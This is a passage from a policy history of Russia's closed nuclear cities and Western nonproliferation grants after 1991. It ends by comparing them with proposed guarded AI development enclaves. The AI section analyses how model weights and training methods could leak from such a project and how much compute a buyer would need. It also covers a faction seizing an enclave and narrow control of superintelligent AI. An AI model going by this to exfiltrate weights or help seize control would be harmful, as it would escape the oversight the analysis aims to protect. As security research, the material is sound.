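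Many of the scientists who wanted to leave had better options than a hostile state. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli, 2014) cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s. *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, also by Ganguli, compared emigrants with those who stayed, in a group of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, and found that the emigrants were younger, more productive and more likely to be men. In Ball and Gerber's survey, younger scientists and men were also more willing to consider working in a hostile state. Western universities and companies may therefore have happened to hire some of the people most likely to accept an Iranian offer. This would have helped less with weapons designers, because secrecy obligations kept most of them in Russia.

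Far more people went into business in Russia than emigrated. Schweitzer wrote that tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. This explains what scientists did in Moscow better than what they did in the closed cities.

Demand may also have been weaker than governments feared, as Domaradskij's unanswered offer to the Chinese embassy suggests. Even an eager buyer faced the kind of barriers that Parachini and colleagues stressed.

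All of these explanations assume that there were few leaks, but the Israeli claims about Iran's foreign helpers cast some doubt on that. Better evidence of the number would probably reduce the credit that the grants, exit controls and patriotism each deserve.

The controls, the scientists' own reluctance and other ways of earning a living probably prevented more sales than the grants did. The grants probably made some recipients less willing to go, but by less than the 13-point gap in the survey, since part of that gap must reflect who applied. They probably made the most difference at the biological institutes, which Iranian recruiters could visit and where an ISTC grant paid several times the usual salary. But few of the scientists on early ISTC grants came from such institutes, and the most grants went to Sarov and Snezhinsk, where leaving was already hard.

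## 2000 to 2026: Russia's recovery, the end of cooperation, and later uses of the method

The wage crisis in the nuclear cities faded between about 2000 and 2003. When RFE/RL reported on Tikhonov's survey in May 2001, falling salaries were still the main worry. Two years later Rumyantsev and Kholodov, writing in Snezhinsk, mentioned only "some problems with unpaid wages". They put the average salary in nuclear research institutes at $209 a month in the first eight months of 2002, about a third more than a year earlier, while consumer prices had risen by about 10 percent. (They print the increase as 137 percent, but this looks like a Russian index in which 100 means no change.)

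Pay kept rising as the economy grew. *The funding of nuclear weapons in the Russian Federation* (Cooper, 2018) reports that Rosatom employees earned an average of 69,700 rubles a month in 2016, which was about $1,100, or 1.8 times the national average. The Rosatom figure covers the whole corporation, and Cooper thinks people working on warheads probably earned more.

Rosatom, a state corporation since 2007, had customers outside the Russian defense budget. Lisa Bergstrom's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, published in WMD Junction, mentions deals to build nuclear power plants in Turkey, Bulgaria and Belarus.

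### Budgets and weapons orders

In the worst years of the 1990s, the Finance Ministry released only about half of the money in the nuclear budget. By the 2010s, according to Cooper, the state always paid the closed cities their annual subsidies in full, under a formula that took account of each city's population, its security rules and the limits these placed on business. The federal budget also has a line called "nuclear weapons complex", which covers making and repairing warheads and building the facilities for this. The table shows actual spending under that line.

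| Year | Billion rubles |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 18.7 |
| 2011 | 27.0 |
| 2012 | 27.5 |
| 2013 | 29.3 |
| 2014 | 36.7 |
| 2015 | 44.4 |
| 2016 | 45.6 |
| 2017 | 44.4 |

Spending more than doubled in seven years, but consumer prices rose by about two-thirds, so the real increase was closer to 40 percent. Most of it came in 2011. These figures also leave out most research. A fuller account exists only for 2012, when Rosatom spent 80.9 billion rubles (about $2.6 billion) on defense, about 40 percent of it on research and development.

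Much of the new work came from missiles. Russia's armament program for 2011 to 2020 set aside 19 trillion rubles to equip the armed forces, about a tenth of it for nuclear forces, and Cooper thinks the nuclear share later rose to 15 percent or more. He infers that Rosatom was developing warheads for the new missiles, especially the Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile. The Sarmat's designer is the Makeyev bureau in Miass, which had one of the country's most important contracts twenty years after its engineers tried to leave for North Korea in 1992.

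The orders came in time to prevent many of the planned dismissals. In 2003 Rumyantsev and Kholodov expected Minatom to lay off 35,000 to 40,000 workers in the closed cities by 2010, including about 10,000 in Sarov. They put Sarov's nuclear workforce at 21,500 in 2000, and it was still 18,400 in 2012, according to the Rosatom data that Cooper uses. Snezhinsk's fell from 9,500 to 9,400. The two sources may not count exactly the same people, but a loss of 10,000 jobs in Sarov would still show in the figures. The atomic energy minister had also announced plans to open Snezhinsk, Novouralsk and several other places, but all ten nuclear cities were still closed in 2018.

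### The risk that remained

Better pay made a foreign offer less tempting. The $5,000 a month that Iran reportedly offered biologists was 50 times the usual Russian salary in 1998. Adjusted for American inflation, the same offer in 2016 would have been about seven times the average salary at Rosatom. That is still a lot of money, but someone with a secure job and regular pay has much more to lose than someone who has gone unpaid for five months.

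The recovery did less for people who had left the institutes. Rumyantsev and Kholodov thought retired specialists were possibly a greater risk than current employees, because they had lost their salaries but still had their knowledge. They wrote that the number of specialists with critical knowledge had continued to grow, although the workforce at the cities' nuclear facilities had halved since the early 1980s. All the experts at NeurOK, a private company that former institute staff had set up in Snezhinsk, left for better-paid jobs in Moscow. They presumably had no need to sell secrets, but the closed city's controls no longer covered them.

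Prosperity also did not stop sales that the authorities approved, and Rosatom had more to offer foreign governments than Minatom did in 1995. The recovery probably removed most of the danger posed by desperate employees. It had much less effect on the other ways knowledge could leave, some of which, such as Danilenko's work in Iran, had been more serious.

### Russia leaves the ISTC

On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC. Russia had applied the center's agreement only provisionally, so a presidential decree was enough to end its participation.

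The government gave no official reason at the time (The Astana Times, *ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015*). Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the center's creation and was now Russia's ambassador in Washington, said the following spring that "the mission has been accomplished" (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*, 2011). Bergstrom gives the Russian case in more detail. Most Soviet-era scientists had died or retired, the state was spending more on science, and Rosatom could outcompete the nuclear industries of the countries still sending aid. Russian officials and security agencies had also complained for years about the center's tax exemption and worried that the center exposed Russia to military and commercial spying.

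Russia no longer needed the center, but suspicion and pride better explain why it wanted to leave, since the grants were free and Russian scientists still liked getting them. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, told The Moscow Times that both the Federal Security Service and the FBI had long worried that scientists on joint projects might accidentally reveal secrets, and that the Russians considered the risk higher. The newspaper also described the Russian government as increasingly seeing foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s. Rosatom, which had to coordinate Russia's part in the center, had little reason to defend it. A columnist in a state newspaper called the job a "burden" for a company now focused on markets.

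The withdrawal took five years. The decree left hundreds of projects in doubt until June 2011, when Russia agreed to let those with approved funding finish before it gave its formal six months' notice. Russia had about 355 projects at the time, worth about $155 million. The Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015. ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* says that the center's papers on its Russian work went to two Russian archives. Researchers therefore need Russian permission to check those records, for example to see what became of the people the center paid.

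#### What the center had spent

By the end of 2010 the ISTC had made more than $850 million in grants and supported about 76,000 scientists, most of them Russian. That is roughly $11,000 per person over 17 years, including equipment, travel and overhead. In 1996 the National Research Council thought the center was neglecting biology, but by 2010 it had done more in the field. The council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) puts spending on the life sciences at $234 million, about a quarter of the grant money, with about 10,000 participants. It is not clear how many of them had ever worked on weapons.

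ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives a much higher total, about $1.5 billion for Russia alone up to 2015. This is hard to reconcile with $850 million for all countries by 2010, even if the higher figure includes running costs and money from outside partners. The center was also responding to Russian criticism and had reason to stress how much Russia had received. The lower figure is a safer guide to what the center paid in grants.

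Russia's rearmament revived the complaint that the center had subsidized weapons institutes. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, told The Moscow Times that whatever good the center had done, "it probably undid by supporting these institutes". Ryan replied that the products of Russia's military industry were nothing to worry about and that the two countries were "not on the verge of war". His reassurance has looked much weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the small size of the center's grants also weakens Sokolski's argument. They averaged about $50 million a year across all its member countries, or 2 percent of what Rosatom spent on defense in 2012. If foreign money helped preserve Russia's ability to build warheads, it did so in the 1990s, when the institutes had much less other funding.

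### Had scientists lost their influence?

Russian scientists had strongly supported the ISTC, but Bergstrom argues that they could not save it because they had lost the political power they had held in the Soviet period. Leading Soviet physicists had helped persuade their government to accept the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group set up seismic stations near the test site at Semipalatinsk, to show that outsiders could verify a complete ban. Half of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had trained and worked as scientists or engineers.

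By 2010 veterans of the security services and rich businessmen had taken over much of this influence. The Academy was the obvious body to replace Rosatom as the ISTC's Russian coordinator, but it had little interest in the job and no access to the secret sites. The government was also pressuring the Academy because it wanted control of the Academy's land. Scientists could not easily appeal to the public, because they had little practice at it and were under strong pressure not to cause trouble.

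The Politburo figure is weak evidence, as Bergstrom partly admits. An engineer who had been a party official for decades would not necessarily have defended a physicist's research grant. The timing also fits her argument poorly, because cooperation with the West was growing in 1996, when scientists already could not get their wages paid and nobody answered the letters from Nechai's institute. The government tolerated the ISTC in those years because it needed the money. Scientists' influence may have helped, but it was never tested against a government that wanted the center gone.

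Influential scientists also did not always favor cooperation. Mikhailov, the former atomic energy minister and Bergstrom's own example, supported nuclear testing and had been willing to discuss selling Iran a centrifuge plant. Her argument is more convincing about the period after 2010, because once the security services decided that foreign contacts were dangerous, nobody with comparable power had a reason to disagree.

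### The center after Moscow

Kazakhstan offered to host the ISTC when it heard that Russia was leaving. The head office moved to Astana in July 2015, and that December the remaining members signed a new agreement, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The agreement took effect in 2017.

The center says it still manages research projects at institutes in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, and it still pays scientists directly and tax-free. But the new agreement broadened its task to limiting the spread of knowledge and materials for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. The center says it has since worked with 100 countries. One current project prepares medical services in ten Southeast Asian countries for such hazards, and others deal with export controls, nuclear forensics and the protection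 of critical infrastructure.

Very little of this is redirection. A doctor who learns to treat radiation injuries has no weapons knowledge to sell, and the training does not give a weapons designer another way to earn a living. The center has kept the administrative tools it developed in Russia, such as tax-free payments and site visits, and uses them for more general security work. This was probably the only way it could survive, because it had lost access to the largest group of people it was created for and many of the rest were reaching retirement.

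IPP had meanwhile extended the original method to Iraq and Libya. Both countries had given up or lost their weapons programs, so their specialists, unlike those in Sarov, had no weapons institute to go back to when a grant ended. This made redirection more necessary but also harder, because no functioning institute could host the work.

Russia, which once hosted the ISTC, now accuses it of taking part in a biological weapons program. The center calls the accusation "patently false" and points out that Russia approved the biological projects in question. It also says that 206 biotechnology projects in Russia received $86 million. A Russian scientist who took a legal ISTC grant in 2005 now has a foreign connection that the state describes as hostile. This would presumably make it harder to recruit participants for a similar program in the future.

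### The end of access

American work on securing nuclear materials in Russia ended before the ISTC's work in Moscow, which had been expected to end sooner. The general agreement that covered Nunn-Lugar aid in Russia expired in June 2013, but some projects continued under another treaty. In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's actions in Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all remaining cooperation. By then the Energy Department had spent more than $1 billion on fences, cameras, accounting systems and training at dozens of sites, and had planned to continue until 2018. Since the 2015 budget, American law has also largely barred the department's nuclear security agency from paying for new work in Russia.

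GAO reported in 2020 that little was known about conditions at the sites, mainly because Americans could no longer visit them. Most direct observations dated from 2014 or earlier. American specialists could no longer check whether the radiation monitors at building entrances worked. They knew Russia had improved its regulations but not whether the sites obeyed them, and they disagreed about whether Russia had replaced the lost American funding. Russia refused GAO's request to interview its officials. Even at the height of cooperation, it had kept the program out of major facilities in three of the closed cities.

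The outside experts GAO interviewed considered theft by insiders the greatest threat to Russia's nuclear material. They thought site managers spent too much on keeping outsiders out and too little on watching their own staff. One expert said the security services had taken more control of the closed cities, which might have reduced the insider threat in the short term, but worried that sites would rely too heavily on guards and let their material accounting systems fall behind.

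These findings are about plutonium and uranium, but the loss of access matters at least as much for weapons knowledge. The ISTC's site visits, the American audits and the surveys of scientists gave outsiders some idea of how desperate people were. If wages stopped again in Sarov or Snezhinsk, foreign governments would probably have to learn of it from intelligence or the Russian press. The remaining agreements are ending too. In autumn 2025 Bellona reported that Russia had formally withdrawn from its agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium.

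### Sarov and Snezhinsk now

Both cities gained residents after 2000. Sarov had 93,493 in 2025, about 10,000 more than in 2000, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *What is Sarov, and why is it central to Russia’s nuclear weapons* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Snezhinsk had about 50,000 in 2016, slightly more than at the start of the century.

Both cities remain closed. Fences and military patrols still surround Sarov, and even Russians need permission to enter, as The Kyiv Independent's *Putin visits center for nuclear weapons research* noted when President Vladimir Putin went there in August 2025. Rindzevičiūtė (2025), in *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city*, had to study Sarov's museums without seeing the city because of severe restrictions on foreigners. She travelled to Moscow for research between 2016 and 2019, before the full-scale war.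 She writes that the Russian government signaled it was watching even research based on open sources. Cooper thinks security is less draconian than in Soviet times. This is surely true of daily life, since residents can now use telephones and the internet, and their city appears on maps.

Recruitment is still difficult. According to Rindzevičiūtė, Rosatom accepts that Sarov does not attract young people from Moscow, and looks for staff at regional universities such as the one in Nizhny Novgorod. The Soviet institute recruited more easily, and at one stage it also promised young scientists an apartment in Moscow. Regular pay has apparently not fully restored Sarov's Soviet-era appeal, perhaps because a graduate can now buy in Moscow what only a closed city used to offer.

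Advertised pay for Russian defense workers rose after the invasion of Ukraine but has since fallen. The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Salaries Fall in First Since Ukraine Invasion* (2025) describes a study by the exiled news site Novaya Gazeta Europe of nearly 600,000 job advertisements from 1,200 military enterprises. Advertised pay rose fastest in the first year of the war, when a surge in state orders caused a labor shortage. In August 2025 it was 10 percent lower than a year earlier, although average pay across the country was still rising. That decline is much less severe than going months without wages. The study covers the defense industry in general, so it is weak evidence about the nuclear institutes, whose funding depends on other orders.

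Five scientists from Sarov died in August 2019 in an accident at Nyonoksa, a missile test site in northern Russia. Russian Life (2020) reports that officials described the accident as a failed test of a power source for a rocket engine, while Western experts suspected a test of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

On the evening of 3 December 2026, an explosion in Sarov killed five more employees of the weapons institute. The institute said that a gunpowder charge had gone off by itself in an experimental workshop making conventional munitions, and that no radiation was released. *Inside Russia's secret nuclear network* (Lastovyria, Khelemendyk and Cole, 2026) presents the workshop as a sign of how closely Russia's scientific institutions are tied to its war effort. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, was more cautious, telling Al Jazeera that the institute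 regularly handles explosives and that munitions were "a bit unusual" but possible. This one workshop does not show how many of the institute's staff now work on the war.

The institute said nothing publicly until the next morning and took another two hours to acknowledge casualties. The IAEA asked the Russian authorities what had happened and, according to Associated Press' *Blast at Russia’s main nuclear arms research center kills 5* (2026), passed on their answer that the accident had occurred during "experimental work involving nonnuclear explosives".

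## 2023 to 2026: isolated AI projects and how their knowledge could spread

The Soviet Union did its most dangerous research in fenced cities, and the fences remained after the state collapsed. Some researchers and government advisers want to guard artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. An AI enclave would be an isolated, guarded site where one or more governments concentrate the development of the most capable AI. No such enclave seems to exist yet, so any account of how one might fail is inference.

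### Proposals for guarded projects

The best-known plan for a national enclave comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that this was necessary because private companies could not keep out China's spies, and only a government had the legal powers and experience to do so. He wanted data centers with no connection to outside networks and guards like those at the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", conditions similar in many ways to those in Sarov in the 1950s.

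In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The phrase does not necessarily imply a closed site, but worries about espionage are a reason to have one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could set up and secure such a program, says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

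International proposals aim instead to stop companies and countries from racing to build AI that nobody can control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, would halt development above a set amount of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Under this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict research, ban large training runs and gather AI chips into monitored facilities, where private owners could keep using them for approved work. This halt would not create an enclave, but one suggested condition for lifting it is the creation of a globally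 monitored development project, which would probably need a guarded site.

Writers on AI security have so far drawn mostly on other parts of nuclear and wartime history. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) opens with Los Alamos, the secret town where the United States built the first atomic bombs. An essay in War on the Rocks describes how the Soviet Union and the United States competed for German scientists after 1945. Neither case closely resembles Russia in the 1990s, because the government behind Los Alamos never weakened and Germany had lost a war.

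Scher and colleagues come closest to making the Soviet comparison. They cite the ISTC as a precedent for tracking AI researchers' employment, and for using incentives as well as penalties to keep researchers who lose their jobs in a halt from doing banned research. They do not discuss what would happen if the government guarding an AI project collapsed. No published work seems to have compared that situation with the closed nuclear cities, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the facts about each.

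### Four ways a sponsor could weaken

An AI enclave whose sponsor ran out of money would probably not end up in the same position as Sarov. Staff were a large part of Sarov's costs, but an enclave would spend heavily on chips and electricity. It could also lawfully sell its work to businesses and the public, who already pay for AI, whereas warheads had only one legal customer. A government short of cash might therefore rent out the chips or sell access to the models, and the researchers might never go unpaid. The danger would come from the institution itself, as it did when Minatom offered to discuss selling Iran a centrifuge plant. An enclave under pressure to earn money would have a reason to be less careful about its customers.

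A change of government could weaken even a well-funded project. New leaders might cancel it, hand it to contractors or drop its safety rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of new models, but a later Congress could take that authority away. Russia was prospering when a single presidential decree took it out of the ISTC. In a democracy, a change of government is the most likely of the four ways a project could weaken, but probably also the mildest, because the guards, the courts and the payroll would still be working.

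If the sponsor split into several states, each could claim the project. When the Soviet Union split, all ten nuclear cities were in Russia, so only Russia inherited them. An international enclave would be easier to break up because its members would already be separate countries. Every departing member could take a complete copy of the project's AI models, whereas a warhead can go to only one country. A negotiated division could therefore spread the technology to more governments than a theft would.

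Finally, a faction could seize the enclave. The nuclear cities offer no example of this, but isolation could help a faction hold the site, since the fences and guards would protect whoever commanded them. The faction might also be small. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company builds an AI much smarter than humans, perhaps one to ten individuals could end up controlling it, and a government project might concentrate control just as narrowly. Civilian grants for the researchers would not address this risk, because the knowledge could be dangerous without leaving the site.

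The Soviet collapse combined the first three, but Russia kept its police, borders and security services throughout. The history of the closed cities is therefore mostly evidence about a sponsor that runs short of money but stays in control.

### How AI knowledge differs from nuclear knowledge

The table compares what could leave a nuclear city with what could leave an AI enclave.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
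|---|---|---|
| What can be copied | Designs and documents, which still need material and skilled people | Model weights, which are a finished product |
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | AI chips and the electricity to run them |
| Tacit skill | Essential for designing and making a weapon | Important for training a new model, much less so for running a copy |
| How fast knowledge ages | Over decades | Within months or a few years, while rivals keep advancing |
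| Research done by the technology itself | None | A growing share |

#### Weights and methods

Bunn and colleagues treated the theft of nuclear material and the sale of expertise as separate dangers. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, share some features with both nuclear material and expertise. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Weights are stored in particular places that guards can protect, as plutonium is, but they can be copied and still remain in place, as knowledge can, so an inventory would not reveal the loss.

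Aschenbrenner compares stealing an AI model's weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. This is an exaggeration, because the weights are useless without computers to run them. But a thief could also copy the weights and pass the copies on, which nobody could do with a stolen bomb.

An enclave would also hold secrets about methods, such as how to train a model with less computing power. Aschenbrenner thought these could be worth as much to China as increasing its computing power tenfold or more, and that a researcher could explain many of them in a short conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people at any one company needed to know in detail how a particular breakthrough worked, but thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets.

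He was fairly optimistic that a serious effort could protect such secrets. He wrote that some trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give away their methods in an hour. But successful firms pay their traders very well, so their example is evidence that prosperous employers can keep such secrets. An enclave with a failing sponsor would be in a different situation.

#### Chips

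A lack of chips could hold back a buyer of AI secrets, as a lack of enriched uranium held back Iran, but chips are much easier to get. The largest AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. Somebody with stolen model weights could probably buy or rent enough chips to run them.

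Training a comparable model would take many more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a December 2026 social media post by Sam McCandlish, the chief architect of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations each, and that outsiders tended to overestimate the number.

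Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week. At the same speed and price per chip, 10,000 of them could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months and would cost roughly $310 million. Many governments and some companies could afford that. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center of that size but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100 chips.

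These figures cover only the final training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because developers run many experiments before they know what to train. A buyer who learned the finished method from an enclave leak could skip most of those experiments and so could save far more than the cost of one run.

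#### How fast the knowledge ages

Kaplan writes that recent growth in what models can do has come more from better algorithms than from extra computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much computing power better algorithms save. They combined scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

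*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is how much extra computing power helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at three families of models. Within each family the developer had used the same methods and data at different sizes, so differences in capability came from computing power alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

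The estimate is very uncertain because *k* differed so much between the three families. Plausible values range from no improvement to a fiftyfold saving each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of a threefold yearly saving. The next table applies both rates to the four-month training run on 10,000 H100 chips.

| Years later | Chips needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year |
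|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 370 | 46 |

At the faster rate, three years from now a group could use a few dozen chips to train a model as capable as one that takes 10,000 chips today, and intelligence services might never find the site.

The lower rows are probably too optimistic about small groups, because many improvements work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one method makes a large run four times as efficient but a much smaller run only 1.1 times as efficient. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2025 study attributes the vast majority of measured progress in the first stage of training to a handful of methods like this. If that is right, the most valuable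 secrets are few and quick to explain, but they are worth much less to a buyer without a large cluster.

The cluster does not have to be enormous, however. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* discusses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer had limited access to the best chips because of American export controls. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,000 chips.

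Fast progress also makes old secrets lose value. Danilenko began his diamond research in the early 1960s, and Iran still wanted his knowledge of explosives in the mid-1990s. If an AI researcher left an enclave with three-year-old methods, a foreign company might already have worked out or surpassed all of them. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). If that gap continued, many stolen secrets would be useful for less than a year.

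But this assumes that everyone else keeps advancing, and several proposals are meant to prevent that. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's article was a response to this proposal. A limit that bound everybody outside an enclave while research continued inside would widen the gap and make the secrets last longer. A successful enclave's secrets would therefore lose their value slowly, more like nuclear secrets, and a leak in its tenth year could be much worse than a leak in its first.

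#### Skill, and research done by AI

Bomb design depended heavily on skills that people learned from experienced colleagues. Nobody seems to have studied AI developers closely enough to know how much their work depends on such skills, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They added up the 2,708 contributors named in six companies' technical reports and allowed for companies that do not publish such lists. But David Luan, who then led Amazon's AGI research, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget. If so few people can do it, much of the skill must be hard to write down.

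The gap between these two numbers resembles the early disagreement over how many Soviet weapons specialists mattered, and Schweitzer's objection to the smallest count applies here too. A foreign AI company that already has capable leaders might need an engineer who knows how to fix one particular problem, but it would not need to hire one of the 150.

Other evidence suggests that much of the valuable knowledge can be put into words. In 2026 METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, studied how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believed competitors could learn something useful just by reading that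 evidence.

AI systems can also supply some of the skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI tries to reproduce the results of existing research. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were close to the maximum. Reproducing a result is easier than discovering one, but it is what a buyer of leaked methods would want to do. Early cyclotron builders often had to hire somebody from Berkeley, but a laboratory with a written account of an AI method might now get a working version by giving the account to a model.

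METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. If so, Anthropic would have worked at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and using AI made it two-thirds faster than that. The redactions make these numbers hard for outsiders to check. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, but even that would be a substantial change in how companies make AI.

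In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are also getting better at research quickly. A buyer could therefore get some of this research help without stealing anything.

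This weakens the most reassuring argument from the nuclear case, that a stolen design is of little use without experienced people. Weights stolen from an enclave could include those of a model that can explain the enclave's methods and help improve on them. Aschenbrenner considered the theft of such a model the worst kind, because a country far behind could use it to automate its own research. That country would still need many chips.

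### Objections to the comparison

Sarov's specialists stayed partly because they had no other employer within reach. AI researchers who left a failing enclave would have good offers from private companies, so the fear that desperate Soviet experts would sell secrets to survive may not carry over to them. But an ordinary job can also spread AI knowledge. A warhead designer who became a trader in Moscow stopped using his knowledge of warheads, while an enclave researcher who joined an AI company would use secret methods at work every day. If the enclave was meant to keep those methods from competing developers, it would have failed even if nobody sold anything to a hostile state.

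The objection is also much weaker under an international halt. Companies could not lawfully employ anyone to do the banned research, so experts whose main skill was building more capable AI would have to retrain or find an employer willing to break the rules. Their position would be closer to that of the weapons designers, although most could probably find other work in software.

Speed is a more serious difference. The Russian crisis lasted most of a decade, and the ISTC took more than two years to approve its first grants without any known disaster. An insider might copy a model's weights in far less time than it took Rubtsov to recruit the engineers in Miass. Many of the obstacles that stopped those engineers, including passports, airports and the need to travel as a group, would not stop a file. The small number of known leaks from the Soviet nuclear cities is therefore poor evidence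 that weights would be safe in an enclave whose sponsor was weakening. The Soviet record is a better guide to how staff and their directors might behave, since unpaid wages, loyalty, supervision and officially approved sales do not depend on what the institute makes.

Some people also doubt that there is much left to leak. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was "getting nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If that were true, the collapse of an enclave would spread little new knowledge. China's seven-month lag is some evidence against it, though a shortage of chips could also explain the lag. And a government would build an enclave to end this kind of access. The better the enclave worked, the more a later collapse could release at once, because the rest of the world would know less about the newest models.

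## What could be done for an AI project whose government is weakening

Foreign governments devised most of their help for the nuclear cities after the crisis had begun, and the ISTC approved no grants for more than two years. Governments would probably have much less time to help a failing AI enclave, and none seems to have published a plan for doing so. Any judgment about how well the 1990s measures would work for an AI project is therefore an inference from their record in Russia and from current evidence on AI researchers' pay, job offers and freedom to travel.

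### Listing who knows what

Russia never gave donors a full list of its weapons experts, so the programs relied largely on scientists' own declarations. An enclave could compile a better list, because its computers could log who had opened which files and run which experiments. The list would have to include system administrators, who could copy the model weights without understanding how the model was trained.

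Companies already draw up similar lists for recruiting. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the market for AI staff, a headhunter estimates that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a very large model. A ByteDance recruiter says the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names at most.

But a list that helps an aid program would help a buyer just as much. Russia withheld its list mostly for security reasons, and an enclave's sponsor would probably do the same. The enclave could instead keep a list from its first day and leave an encrypted copy with an outside body, which could open it only under conditions agreed in advance. It would have to do this while the sponsor was still strong, because a government in crisis would have little reason to trust outsiders with the list.

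### Emergency pay in a market full of offers

A mid-level weapons researcher in the mid-1990s earned about $100 a month and was often paid late. Anthropic's compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That average covers all staff and presumably includes a lot of stock. At OpenAI, stock alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

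Pay in China is much lower but still high by local standards. 虎嗅网's *大厂疯抢AI人* (2026) puts average monthly pay in early 2026 at 74,441 yuan (about $10,300) for algorithm researchers and 132,796 yuan (about $18,400) for AI scientists and team leaders. Elite specialists can get 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

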